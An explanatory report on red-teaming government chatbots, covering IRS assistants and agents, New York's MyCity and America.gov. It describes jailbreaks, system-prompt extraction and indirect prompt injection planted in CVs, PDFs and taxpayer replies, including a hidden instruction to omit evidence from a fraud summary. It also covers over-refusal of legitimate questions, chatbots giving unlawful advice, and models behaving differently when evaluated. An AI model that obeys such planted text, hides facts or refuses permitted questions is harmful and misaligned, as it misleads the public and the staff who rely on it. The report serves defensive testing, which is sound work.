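# Red-teaming government chatbots: the IRS assistants and the risk that comes with data access

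## What government chatbots are and what red-teaming tests

A government chatbot is a program that a public agency uses to exchange text with citizens or its own staff. Some chatbots send answers that an employee wrote beforehand. Others generate replies with a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and a few can also look up records or change an account. Red-teaming is structured testing in which people or programs act as adversaries and try to make a system fail, so that the agency can find weaknesses before someone else does. Chat is one of many government uses of AI. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, had 126 active AI uses in June 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress.

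The effect of a hostile message to a government chatbot depends on what kind of system the chatbot is and what it can access. Suppose a taxpayer opens the chat window on a tax agency's website and types a message meant to make the assistant show another person's balance. If the chatbot picks from prewritten answers, it returns a menu or an apology. If an LLM writes the replies but can read only the agency's public web pages, the same message may produce a false or embarrassing paragraph, but not the balance, because the assistant has no way to look it up. If the assistant has a tool for searching accounts, it may show the actual balance.

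### Three kinds of system

A scripted chatbot matches a keyword or button press to an answer written in advance and displays it. The IRS's collection chatbot, in service since December 2021, works this way, according to TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit by the inspector general who oversees the agency. Users can't make such a program say anything that isn't already in its file, though the answers there may still be wrong. An attacker can also still target the web page, the payment link, or the human employee who takes over when the chatbot has no scripted answer.

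An LLM assistant composes each reply, usually from instructions and documents that the agency supplies. Many use retrieval, in which software searches a store of documents for the passages closest to the user's question and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes an answer from those passages. Citizens can ask questions in their own words, but the model can produce sentences that no official has approved. An attacker may also get the assistant to disclose its hidden instructions, known as the system prompt. The taxonomy of adversarial machine learning published by the US federal standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), cites research in which a small, fixed set of queries extracted more than 60 percent of the prompts for certain pairings of model and dataset. It is safer for an agency to assume that strangers will read its system prompt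 when writing it.

An AI agent is an LLM assistant that can call tools, such as searching records, sending messages or changing an account. It runs in a loop in which the model requests a tool, the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model decides on the next step. FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* describes a pilot in which an agent would read what a taxpayer sends in, summarize it, build a case and pass it to an employee for the decision. Keeping the decision with a person is a safeguard, but it is weaker if the person sees only the summary, because whoever sent the material could have influenced the summary.

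All three can look like the same chat box on a web page, so a tester has to ask the agency how the chatbot is built before deciding which attacks are worth trying.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Before an LLM produces a word, the surrounding software assembles its input. For a tax assistant, the input might begin with the agency's instructions (such as "answer only tax questions" and "give no legal advice"), continue with passages from retrieved pages and earlier messages, and end with the taxpayer's new message. The software turns all of this into one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then estimates which token should come next, adds it to the sequence, and repeats.

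That procedure does not distinguish the agency's text, as commands, from everyone else's, as material to work on. Developers try to add the distinction by putting markers around the different parts and training models to favor the agency's instructions over anything that merely looks like an instruction. But the markers are themselves tokens, and the preference is a tendency learned from examples. The tendency holds most of the time, but the software does not enforce it.

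Prompt injection is usually compared to SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. NIST draws this parallel because both flaws come from mixing data with instructions. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the comparison is dangerous. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, he writes that programmers can properly fix SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never executes the data. LLMs have no equivalent separation, because "there is only ever 'next token'". He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and that an organization that cannot tolerate the remaining risk should perhaps not use an LLM for the job.

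*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) formally defined this separation for models that answer a single message and offered a way to estimate its degree from a model's replies alone. The paper also tested whether better prompts or further training could increase it. The fact that separation is a matter of degree in these models lends some support to David C's case, since a database that receives command and data separately needs no such measurement.

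### Jailbreaks and planted instructions

Two kinds of attack follow from the single stream, and the difference between them is who writes the hostile text.

A jailbreak is user input that makes a model do what its developer or deployer has told it not to do. NIST tested for jailbreaks with a harmless task in the pilot of ARIA, its programme for evaluating AI applications. Testers tried to make a chatbot reveal the endings of television series that it was supposed to discuss without giving away the plot (NIST, 2025). The spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information.

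NIST's taxonomy divides manual jailbreaks into two broad families. Some exploit the conflict between the model's training to follow the user and its training to refuse. Others put a request into a form that the model understands but its safety training rarely covered, such as an unusual encoding or a less common language. The second family is awkward for governments because an agency that serves immigrants in a dozen languages has good reason to keep languages that a company might switch off rather than test. The agency therefore has to test them.

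An attacker can carry out an indirect prompt injection without talking to the assistant. The attacker plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a form, email or web page, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks an LLM to score job applications. One candidate has hidden an instruction in his CV to approve him for interview, and the model follows it. The recruiter may never find out. NIST points out that the victim of an indirect injection is often the system's own user, like the recruiter, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

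| Attack | Scripted chatbot | LLM assistant that reads public pages | AI agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Does not apply | Produces false or forbidden text, or reveals the system prompt | Can also trigger tool calls that the agency never intended |
| Indirect prompt injection | Does not apply | Works only if the attacker can add or alter a page that the assistant retrieves | Can arrive in any letter, form or email that the agent reads |
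| Conventional software attack | Applies | Applies | Applies, and the logins behind the tools become a target |

The middle column calls for some caution because a single public document may be enough to do damage, although an agency's own website is mostly safe. NIST cites work in which researchers crafted one poisoned document that could serve several different hostile aims once it was in the store an assistant searches. Attackers have far more places to put such a document when an assistant searches the open web.

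David C's rule of thumb for agents is to imagine that the attacker controls the tools directly and ask what the worst outcome would be. Filters offer limited protection, and he warns in particular against lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can always rephrase.

### How red-teaming differs from other kinds of testing

Agencies already test their software, and the kind of testing closest to red-teaming is accuracy evaluation, in which testers ask an assistant a fixed set of ordinary questions and count the good answers. TIGTA's auditors did something like this when they listed questions that the IRS's collection chatbot failed to recognize. In its design document for ARIA, NIST says that such model testing is meant to confirm claimed capabilities, while red-teaming is meant to stress-test a system and try to induce risks.

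An assistant that answers 99 percent of ordinary questions correctly is doing well. But if a guardrail (a filter or instruction meant to block unwanted output) stops 99 percent of attacks, an attacker who makes a hundred independent attempts still has about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures, so the true chance is probably higher.

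In a conventional penetration test, an adversary targets the network and software around a service. The flaws found tend to be isolated mistakes, such as a misconfigured access control, that a developer can often correct with a small code change. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) explains that AI models fail differently. Their failures are hard to predict or trace to a cause, and many have no known fix. An attack that fails once may succeed on the next try because the model's output varies. The paper therefore advises testers to report each class of weakness as well as individual instances, and to build layers of protection around the model on the assumption that it will sometimes fail.

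Some researchers want AI red-teaming to merge with conventional red-teaming rather than become a separate trade, partly because each has a blind spot. Drawing on a review of published work, they found that none of 69 papers on conventional red teams mentioned exploiting an AI component, while none of 99 papers on AI red teams reported the scanning and vulnerability analysis that conventional teams routinely do. Other researchers favor separate disclosure centers and bug bounties for AI because they think old rules will constrain a new field. The paper counts are weak evidence of what working teams do, since much of their work is never published. Merging still seems right for a government assistant, because a jailbreak that ends in a stolen tax record involves both a language model and a database permission, and a team that examines only one of them would miss part of the attack. Microsoft's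 *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) similarly describes the aim as emulating real attacks on complete systems, which goes beyond what benchmarks of the model alone can measure.

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) reports that red-teaming of generative AI remains fragmented and has no standard method. Two agencies that both claim to have red-teamed a chatbot may therefore have done very different things. One may have hired specialists for a month, while another may have held a public exercise of the kind *Reality Check* (2025) describes, in which people with no training in attacks look for failures that experts would not think of, including failures across languages and cultures.

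Monitoring begins once real users arrive. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists security as one of six things to monitor, along with others such as whether the system still works as intended and whether it complies with the rules. The paper gives several reasons why tests before launch cannot replace monitoring. Controlled environments leave out much of what real people do, the same input can produce different outputs, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use. However, monitoring tends to find a leak after it has begun. David C sees some room for early warning, because attackers usually have to refine an attack, and a run of failed tool calls in the logs may show that one is being prepared.

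*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces red-teaming from military war games through cybersecurity to AI, and argues that companies that test only finished products have lost its original purpose of challenging a plan in advance. Before signing a contract, an agency can easily ask whether an assistant needs access to accounts at all, which is much harder to do a week before launch.

### What is different about a public agency

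Taxpayers who distrust the IRS chatbot cannot switch to another federal tax agency the way bank customers can switch banks, and the law requires most people with enough income to file with the IRS. They can telephone instead, but the IRS introduced chat partly to reduce calls. If the assistant is badly defended, the agency therefore cannot learn of the problem by losing users to a competitor, as a business could.

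A government chatbot's answers also carry official authority, so people have less reason to check them than they would a stranger's tax advice. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) warns that inaccurate or insufficient information from a chat service could lead taxpayers to file inaccurate returns. An attacker who can plant text in an agency's assistant can exploit the same trust, because a link to a fake login page is far more convincing when it appears in the government's own chat window.

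The IRS also holds details of people's income, employers and families, which they must provide. Section 6103 of the US tax code forbids disclosing tax account information to unauthorized persons. Jim Clifford, an IRS official, told FedScoop that fraudsters make approximately 1 billion attempts a month to get information from the agency that they have no right to. The figure is his own and covers every route into the agency, most of which have nothing to do with chatbots, but it suggests that fraudsters would quickly try a new route.

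Agencies are also unusually exposed to planted instructions. A company can decline to open an attachment from a stranger, but a tax agency that asks a taxpayer for an explanation has to read the reply, even if it already suspects that taxpayer of fraud.

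## Public chatbots with no access to personal records: MyCity and America.gov

New York City's MyCity chatbot and the federal site America.gov are LLM assistants that answer from public web pages. Neither had private records to leak during the events described here, but both still embarrassed their governments in response to ordinary questions, without being attacked.

### What MyCity got wrong

Mayor Eric Adams announced the MyCity chatbot in October 2023 as a way for business owners to ask about city rules. It ran on Microsoft's Azure AI services and drew on more than 2,000 city web pages for businesses. The city promoted it as the first citywide use of such technology and promised "actionable and trusted information", according to Allen's (2024) Reuters article *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws*. On the chatbot's page, the city described it as "trained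 to provide you official NYC Business information" and warned in a small note that it might occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content.

Five months after the launch, reporters at The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, tested the chatbot with questions a landlord or restaurant owner might ask. They published the results on March 29, 2024, as *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (retitled *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law By This NYC AI Chatbot* when it reappeared in 2026). The chatbot told them that buildings did not have to accept Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy, but city law bars landlords from rejecting tenants over their source of income, except in some small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family also lives.

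The other answers were about as bad. The chatbot said that a restaurant could refuse cash (the city council had outlawed that in 2020), that employers could take their workers' tips, and that no rules covered telling staff about schedule changes. It also suggested that a funeral home could hide its prices, which federal rules prohibit. When Rosalind Black, housing director at the legal aid group Legal Services NYC, then tested the chatbot herself, it said that a landlord could lock out a tenant and charge any rent. But the law protects tenants from lockouts once they have lived somewhere for 30 days, and it limits the rent on the city's many rent-stabilized apartments.

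The Markup could not tell whether anyone had acted on these answers, though the head of a restaurant trade group said that a business owner had alerted him to inaccuracies. If a landlord did follow the advice on vouchers, the person harmed would be a tenant who had never seen the chatbot. That harm would be hard to find afterwards, because the tenant would know only that the landlord had refused them.

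Microsoft declined to comment and the city gave no technical explanation, so the cause of the errors can only be inferred. In several of them, the chatbot said that a rule did not exist. A retrieval system is poorly suited to making that claim, because the model receives only the few passages that the search returned. If the search misses the page about the cash law, nothing in the model's input contradicts a confident "no". A red team can test for this weakness by choosing rules that the agency's pages mention rarely, or in unexpected words, and asking whether a business may ignore them. An acceptable reply would say that the chatbot found no rule, not that none exists. Testers should also phrase some questions as requests for permission, since owners who hope for a yes tend to ask that way.

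The answers also varied from one attempt to the next. One Markup reporter got the correct answer about vouchers, but ten colleagues asked the same question and all got the wrong one. A tester who asked once and got the correct answer would have marked the question as passed. Rarer errors are harder to catch. If an assistant gives an unlawful answer one time in ten and the attempts are independent, ten attempts will miss the error about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰), and a team needs 29 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. The team then has to repeat the tests in every language the agency serves, because The Markup found similar errors in other languages.

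### The city's response

At a panel in March 2024, Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner of small business services, brought up an Air Canada chatbot whose wrong answer about bereavement refunds had led to a lawsuit. "That can't happen to government," he said, in a recording that The Markup's partner newsroom THE CITY obtained.

After the investigation came out, Adams promised to fix the problems but kept the chatbot online. His chief adviser compared it to early MapQuest, an online map service that improved with time. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called the decision to keep it online "reckless and irresponsible", according to NYU's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*.

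A few reporters at The Markup found the chatbot's errors by asking basic questions about housing and wages, and the city could have found them the same way before launch. The city's position has some merit, since real users do ask things that testers never think of. A spokesperson also said that the chatbot had already given thousands of people timely, accurate answers, but the city offered no accuracy figure to support this.

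The city rewrote the warnings on the chatbot's page to call it a beta product and advise visitors not to treat its replies as legal or professional advice, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024). When a reporter then asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered, "Yes, you can use this bot for professional business advice."

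A disclaimer on a web page has no effect on the model unless someone also puts it into the model's input, and even then the model may not follow it. Testers should therefore check each disclaimer against the assistant's answers. They can ask the assistant whether its answer binds the agency, whether an inspector would waive a fine for someone who relied on it, or whether it has just filed a form for the user. An assistant without tools can't file anything, but it can still generate a false claim that it has, or a promise it can't carry out. In its MyCity investigation, The Markup recalled pranksters who tricked a car dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell vehicles for a dollar.

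The city also improved some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions that the chatbot would take. But in January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible savings, putting its cost at around half a million dollars. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the city reportedly spent nearly $600,000 on building the chatbot's foundations, and its running costs are unclear. By February 4 the city had taken it down, more than two years after the beta test began. The notice that replaced it, reproduced in VICE's *NYC's New Mayor Is Killing the City's Faulty, Sketchy Chatbot*, said that the "beta test has ended".

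In October 2026 Mamdani's administration proposed a rule for companies that use automated customer service. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reported that businesses would have to disclose such systems and let customers choose a person instead. They would also have to avoid responding with irrelevant or incorrect information, which MyCity would have had trouble doing.

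### What America.gov is

President Donald Trump launched America.gov on September 29, 2026, as a single point of access to federal services. Joe Gebbia, the government's chief design officer and a co-founder of Airbnb, led the project at the National Design Studio. Trump named Edward Coristine, a member of the DOGE team that Elon Musk founded, as its lead engineer, according to FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together*. Gebbia said the site used the models Gemini, from Google, and Grok, from Musk's company SpaceXAI. Google confirmed its involvement, but SpaceXAI had not publicly announced its own when Engadget published *There's now an official US government AI chatbot*.

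Gebbia told CNBC that the chatbot uses retrieval and that its replies rest only on official sources, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Biały Dom uruchamia rządowego chatbota*. At the launch event he said more loosely that the site was "trained specifically on one official source of truth". New York had used the word "trained" in much the same way. The difference between retrieval and training matters to a tester because Gemini and Grok are general-purpose models trained on far more than government pages, and what they learned can appear in an answer whatever the search returns.

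Users don't need an account. According to the site's privacy notice, it may use their approximate location, and the AI providers do not keep prompts or responses. People can type, speak or upload a PDF, as Oberoi (2026) noted in *The US government now has an AI chatbot*.

A reviewer for the conservative outlet Blaze News tested the limits of America.gov and published his findings on October 7 in *Taxes, licenses, benefits* (2026). The chatbot gave him the tax deadline and a link to free filing options, but it could not fill in a return, check one or give tax advice. It produced a checklist for renewing a driver's license but could not confirm which states ask for a Social Security number at renewal. It did best on public benefits, listing programs by state with links and phone numbers. On voting, it gave registration deadlines and candidates' names but would not recommend a candidate. He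 found no way for it to act on a user's behalf.

### The same questions, one day apart

America.gov contradicted several of the president's claims on its first day, but by the second it was declining to discuss some of them. An AFP report, published in The Straits Times as *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump*, compared its answers to a question about the 2020 election. The New Republic's *Trump Reprograms Government AI Chatbot to Stop Fact-Checking His Lies* collected more examples, partly from posts by users and by the CNN reporter Daniel Dale.

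| Question | September 29 | September 30 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there widespread fraud in the 2020 election? | Official findings showed none that changed the result | Declined | The Straits Times, The New Republic |
| How many people will lose Medicaid and other services under Trump's 2025 budget law? | 10.4 million would lose health insurance by 2034, by the Congressional Budget Office's estimate | Declined | The New Republic |
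| Did that law make the poorest poorer and the richest richer, on average? | "Yes" | Declined | The New Republic |
| How many children will die because of cuts to foreign aid? | A study's estimate of 4.5 million additional deaths under age five by 2030 | Declined | The New Republic |
| Was inflation under Biden the worst ever? | No | Still no, according to AFP; declined, according to Dale | The Straits Times, The New Republic |

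The change may have started even earlier. Business Today's *Trump launches redesigned America.gov with AI chatbot* reported that the site began declining to answer "political questions", including whether Trump had ever been impeached, while the launch was still under way.

Nobody has explained the cause. AFP wrote that it was unclear whether the administration had altered the settings. The White House said that America.gov "will continue to be updated" to provide "the most accurate and reliable federal information and resources". The New Republic, a left-leaning magazine, concluded that someone at the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that hosts the site's infrastructure, had probably changed the chatbot to protect the president, but this is a guess about both the person and the motive. The change probably came from a new instruction or filter rather than chance variation,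 because different users asking about different subjects all got nearly the same phrase about not providing "political commentary".

The conflicting results on inflation show why this sort of evidence needs caution. AFP and Dale may have worded the question differently or asked at different times, and the same model can answer the same question in two ways. America.gov may also reuse answers. According to its privacy notice, the site may store a response for up to two hours and retrieve it using a hash, a short code computed from the text of the prompt. If users share that store, ten people who type an identical question within two hours may all get the same saved answer. A team that repeated The Markup's ten-person check on America.gov would have to vary the wording or spread out the attempts. It should also wait two hours after a fix before testing it.

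### Over-refusal as the cost of a fix

Over-refusal happens when an assistant declines a legitimate request because it resembles one it should decline. Hurried fixes tend to cause it, since the quickest way to stop an embarrassing answer is to add an instruction or filter that covers the whole topic, including legitimate questions about it.

An agency can have good reasons to keep its chatbot out of politics. People use America.gov to find out about passports and benefits, and many taxpayers would object to a government website that argued with a politician of either party. Some of the refusals on the second day are easy to defend for those reasons. The question about rich and poor required a one-word verdict on a disputed law. The estimate of child deaths came from a study, and unless that study is published on a government page, the chatbot broke the site's promise to use only official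 sources when it gave the estimate on the first day.

Other refusals are harder to defend. The Congressional Budget Office is an official source, and someone who depends on Medicaid has a practical reason to ask about coverage. Congressional records show whether the House impeached a president. In these cases the site called the request political and declined to provide the kind of information it exists to provide. A user who gets that reply may reasonably conclude that the government has no figures.

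In October 2026, 8 percent of US adults said they were using AI chatbots for information about that year's elections, according to Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026). Of those, 40 percent wanted practical help, such as how to register or where to vote, some of which America.gov could provide, and 71 percent were checking the accuracy of things they had heard about candidates or issues. The survey covered chatbots in general, so it doesn't show how many people took such questions to America.gov.

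Testers can measure over-refusal by writing two lists before anyone changes the system, one of questions the assistant should decline and one of questions on the same topics that it should answer. Suppose each list has 100 questions. Before a fix, the assistant wrongly answers 20 from the first list and wrongly declines 2 from the second. After the fix, it wrongly answers 1 and wrongly declines 30. A team that reports only the first list will call this a success, although the assistant now makes 31 mistakes instead of 22. The agency needs both numbers to decide whether the fix is worth it, and the answer depends on which mistakes do more harm.

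Testing for political even-handedness also requires matched questions. A tester might ask whether Bill Clinton was impeached and then whether Donald Trump was, or request official cost estimates for one law from each party, and compare the content of the answers and the rate of refusal. The news reports about America.gov contain no such pairs, and nearly all their examples concern Trump or his policies. They show that the chatbot became less willing to discuss him, but not whether it treated his opponents the same way. The White House budget office (OMB) has rules on unbiased AI, so even-handedness is also a question of compliance.

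### A poem that was probably a joke

Some odd behavior is deliberate, and a red team that reports it as a failure wastes time. A Bluesky user found that typing "Play Minecraft" into America.gov produced a bureaucratic version of the poem that ends the video game, with "the universe" changed to "the republic". The chatbot then denied having written it, even when the user uploaded a PDF of the conversation. Engadget's *The US government's new AI chatbot gives Minecraft's end poem a bureaucratic twist* treated the episode as plagiarism and possibly hallucination.

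The same article mentions two other hidden jokes on the site. Entering the Konami code, a key sequence known to gamers, switches the site to a 1980s style, and typing "hotdog" turns the search bar into a hot dog. Somebody built those on purpose, so the poem was probably a third, although no one involved has confirmed it. That would also explain the denial. If ordinary web code displayed a prewritten poem, the model may never have received it as part of the conversation and would have had no record of it. A tester could settle this by asking the developers.

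The Bluesky user's more important finding was that the chatbot declined to discuss Mississippi's laws on child marriage, a legitimate question about a serious subject. In the Blaze News test, the same site produced a checklist for a marriage license. The site's focus on federal matters could justify sending the user to a state website, but declining altogether gives no help to a person who may need it.

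### Security claims and the next phase

At the launch, Trump said that America.gov "cannot, in theory, be hacked into", then added that people "always figure a way", according to The New Republic's *Trump Casually Admits His New AI Tool Can Probably Be Hacked*. No security test of the site appears to be public. The White House did not immediately answer FedScoop's questions about how the site protects privacy or what contracts cover the models.

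Because America.gov has no accounts or records, a security tester should probably try its PDF upload first. Suppose a fraudster emails someone a fake tax notice, and the recipient uploads it to America.gov to ask whether it is genuine. Text planted in the file could lead the assistant to say the notice is genuine or to repeat the fraudster's phone number. The attacker would get no data but would gain the government's apparent endorsement. There are no public reports of anyone doing this. A tester would need only a PDF with a harmless instruction planted in it.

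Mary Bati, the National Design Studio's chief information officer, described plans to expand America.gov in an interview that FedScoop covered in *Next up for America.gov?*. In the second phase, users will verify their identity through Login.gov, the government's sign-in service, and then reach services such as Medicare and Social Security from the chatbot. She expected online passport applications to begin in December 2026. Agencies will still run their own systems and make their own decisions, with the site serving as what she called a "doorway".

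On November 5, Amy Gleason, who heads the US DOGE Service, said she expects the site eventually to perform work for its users, according to MeriTalk's *Gleason Envisions AI Agent-Assisted Government Services*. She asked how people could limit what an agent may do for them or revoke its access later. She noted that an agent with a user's login can have the same access as the user, even if the user wanted help with only a few tasks. The government would then have to repeat any tests it ran on the September version, because a planted instruction that could previously only distort an answer might now cause the agent to submit a form.

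## The IRS's chatbots and AI agents

The IRS already runs systems that can open people's records, which America.gov cannot yet do. "The IRS assistant" could mean any of at least six systems, and in two of them the taxpayer chats with a human employee. The table lists them roughly in order of how much they can access. "Authenticated" means the IRS has verified the user's identity.

| System | Date | What replies | What it can reach | What it can do |
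|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection chatbot | December 2021 | Prewritten answers | Help pages and payment links | Point people to a way of making a one-time payment |
| Unauthenticated live chat | November 2017 | An IRS employee | General tax information | Answer common questions |
| Authenticated live chat | June 2019 | An IRS employee | The taxpayer's account | Set up payment plans |
| Authenticated voice bot | June 2022 | Speech software | Balance, payment history, transcripts | Set up and change payment plans |
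| Agentforce | Announced November 2025 | AI agents for staff | Cases in three IRS offices | Search and summarize; no final decisions or payments, according to the vendor |
| Fraud-case pilot | No deployment date | An AI agent for staff | What taxpayers send in, and possibly more | Build a case for an employee to decide |

### Systems that taxpayers use

The collection chatbot serves people who owe tax or have not filed a return. It is available on four IRS web pages, including the one for payments, and can transfer users to an employee, but it has no access to their accounts.

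People type personal details into chatbots that don't need them, so even a chatbot with no access to records can accumulate personal data. An IRS privacy assessment for a public virtual assistant discusses how to mask names and addresses in the transcripts, and notes that this is harder without past examples of how people phrase them. According to GAO, the IRS also has AI that analyzes transcripts of calls between taxpayers and its staff. If the agency used an LLM to analyze chat transcripts too, someone could plant instructions for that LLM by typing them into a harmless chatbot.

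Live chat began as a pilot in which employees could answer only general questions. In an authenticated session, an employee can discuss the taxpayer's account. Another IRS privacy assessment gives the example of a taxpayer who asks how much it would take to pay off a tax lien. The employee types the balance into the chat, and the system keeps the transcript.

Although an attacker can't jailbreak an employee, they can impersonate a taxpayer, and employees also make mistakes on their own. TIGTA reviewed the transcripts of 40 employees whose records suggested overlapping chats and found that 24 had worked on several at once. Twelve of them had at least one authenticated chat open at the time, which raises the risk of sending one taxpayer's details to another. The auditors did not choose the sample at random, so these figures don't measure how common the practice was. Managers believed that staff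 handled authenticated chats one at a time, but two employees at different sites told the auditors that they were allowed to handle several. The IRS says it changed the software in April 2025 to limit employees to one chat at a time, whether authenticated or not.

In March 2025 the IRS also began testing a way for employees to authenticate taxpayers partway through a chat by sending them a login link. This spares taxpayers who chose the wrong option earlier from starting again. It also gets them used to seeing login links in a chat window, and a fraudster with a copy of the page would send the same kind of link.

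The authenticated voice bot can do more to an account than any of the text chatbots in the table. According to *Using voice and chat bots to improve the collection taxpayer experience* (Guillot, 2022), by September 2022 callers could set up a payment plan, change the amount or date of their payments, request account transcripts, and hear their payment history and current balance. About five million taxpayers were eligible. In roughly three and a half months, the authenticated bots handled more than a million calls and created, changed or extended about 7,600 payment plans, covering over $50 million in tax owed.

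To use it, callers created a PIN with their most recent IRS bill and some basic personal information, according to an IRS news release (2022). An estranged spouse or a mail thief may have both, and could get through without manipulating the software. A red team that only tried clever phrasing on the voice bot would miss this attack.

Neither 2022 description says that the voice bot uses an LLM to generate its replies. Guillot describes software that interprets natural speech and lets callers navigate an automated phone system. The voice bot may therefore be much less capable in conversation than MyCity's chatbot, which could write a paragraph on any city rule, though it could not access any accounts.

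Testers also can't rely on the word "AI" in IRS documents to learn how a system works. In one privacy assessment, the IRS answered "Yes" to a question about AI for a chatbot that only lets users select from options leading to help articles. In another, for a chat service connected with audits and unreported income, the IRS answered "No", although the question explicitly included chatbots. The IRS's *Taxpayer Services (TS) Accounts Management (AM) International Chatbot and Live Chat* states that its virtual assistants use AI.

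The IRS has at least experimented with a generative AI chatbot for tax help. Its directory of privacy assessments lists a proof of concept for one in Volunteer Income Tax Assistance, a programme in which volunteers prepare people's returns for free. The file is dated April 2026. It is unclear from the listing whether the chatbot can read any taxpayer's records.

### Agents that work for staff

Agentforce is software from Salesforce for building AI agents. Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* reported that the IRS would use it in three offices: the Office of Chief Counsel, which employs the agency's lawyers; the Taxpayer Advocate Service, which helps people resolve problems with the IRS; and the Office of Appeals, which handles disputes. Its tasks would include summarizing cases and searching for information. Axios described this as the agency's first use of AI agents.

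Paul Tatum, a Salesforce executive, told Axios that the agents come with "a lot of guardrails" and may not make final decisions or disburse funds. Those limits are sensible, but they don't restrict what an agent can read. An agent that summarizes cases has to read them, and a leak of what it has read would harm taxpayers even if no money moved. Researchers have used planted text to extract customer records from Agentforce, the product behind these agents, in an attack known as ForcedLeak.

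The Taxpayer Advocate Service's case system, Phoenix, gives some idea of the data an AI agent could reach. According to a privacy assessment by the IRS (2025), Phoenix runs on Salesforce, stores Social Security numbers and uses them to look up taxpayers and cases. It also receives data from other IRS record systems. A manager must approve each employee's access, and employees get only the privileges that their regular work requires, a rule known as the principle of least privilege. Whether this rule also limits an agent depends on whose permissions the agent uses.

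The IRS approved that assessment in June 2025, about five months before the Agentforce announcement, and answered "No" when asked whether the system used AI. That may well have been correct at the time. But if the agency later added an agent, an assessment of a system without AI would be little help in deciding what the agent should be able to access.

Text from outside the agency also reaches Phoenix. House and Senate staff use the Congressional Portal to submit requests on behalf of constituents, which become cases in Phoenix (IRS, 2026). The portal holds between 100,000 and a million records about members of the public and gains about 250,000 a year. In its February 2026 assessment of the portal, the IRS warns that approved users may see more than intended because a colleague shared a record with them or an administrator put them in the wrong group.

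Such mistakes matter more when an agent does the searching. An employee with access to a thousand irrelevant cases will probably never open them, but an agent that searches everything its permissions allow could include one in a summary. The IRS again answered "No" to the question about AI for the portal, so the assessment is not evidence that any agent reads these requests. But the requests end up in the case system of an office that was due to get Agentforce, so a tester would need to ask the IRS whether the agent can read them there.

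Both assessments also state that the agency uses or plans to use sensitive data outside the live system, in the kind of environment developers use for building and testing. For the portal, the IRS required approval and a data-use form. A red team should know this before it starts, because attacking a test copy that contains real records could leak them.

The IRS already uses machine-learning models to flag anomalies in tax returns, and compares the flagged returns with other data to judge the risk of identity theft or fraud. In the fraud-case pilot, an AI agent would then organize correspondence and read the pages that taxpayers send back, IRS official Jim Clifford told FedScoop. He had no date for deployment, but he expected the tool to spread to other parts of the IRS if it proved successful.

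A fraudster's reply could contain a hidden instruction telling the agent to leave out a mismatch between two employers' figures. If the agent follows it, the fraudster has stolen nothing, but the employee receives a case that looks complete and is missing its most important fact. A tester could check for this by submitting the same reply with and without a harmless planted instruction and comparing the summaries.

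Clifford did not specify what else the agent could read. To "build a case" it would probably need the tax return and perhaps some of the data the IRS used to flag it. If it could also search other people's returns, a planted instruction might make it copy their details into the file. At the same event, Clifford called for more data-sharing between agencies and with state and local governments. He was talking about fighting fraud in general, not the pilot, but any shared data the agent could search would increase the harm from a successful attack.

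### What the June 2026 audit tested

TIGTA's audit is the most detailed public account of how well an IRS chat service works, but it covered only the collection function's chatbot and live chat. According to GAO, the IRS had 11 voice bots and two chatbots in June 2025, with nearly 25 million sessions in that year's filing season, up from just over 5 million the year before. The audit tested none of the voice bots, so it left out most of the agency's public-facing bots, including the one that could change payment plans.

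In March 2025 the auditors followed 206 paths through the chatbot, each from the opening prompt to the closing survey. They found that 29 of the responses, or 14 percent, needed improvement. Some led to broken links, while others gave too little detail, for example by linking to a form without explaining how to fill it in.

The search box did much worse. The auditors typed in 53 keywords, and for 44 of them the chatbot either did not recognize the keyword or gave an insufficient response. It did not recognize "Debit Card," even though the service is meant to help people pay. The Spanish version had no search box. The IRS said it had since corrected the links and responses and had asked its vendor to add a search box in Spanish.

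For some terms it didn't recognize, the chatbot displayed programming code. TIGTA rightly listed this as a service failure, but a security tester would also want to see the code. It might be harmless formatting, or it might reveal how the page communicates with other systems.

The IRS's live chat records were unreliable. Its statistical reports showed one employee handling as many as 603 chats at once, although the software allowed a maximum of three. Managers agreed that the figure was wrong. The agency's technical staff suspected that employees were leaving finished chats open, which the software closed only after four hours. This would have inflated the recorded length of each chat and the number that appeared to overlap. By December 2025, the IRS and its vendor still had not found the root cause.

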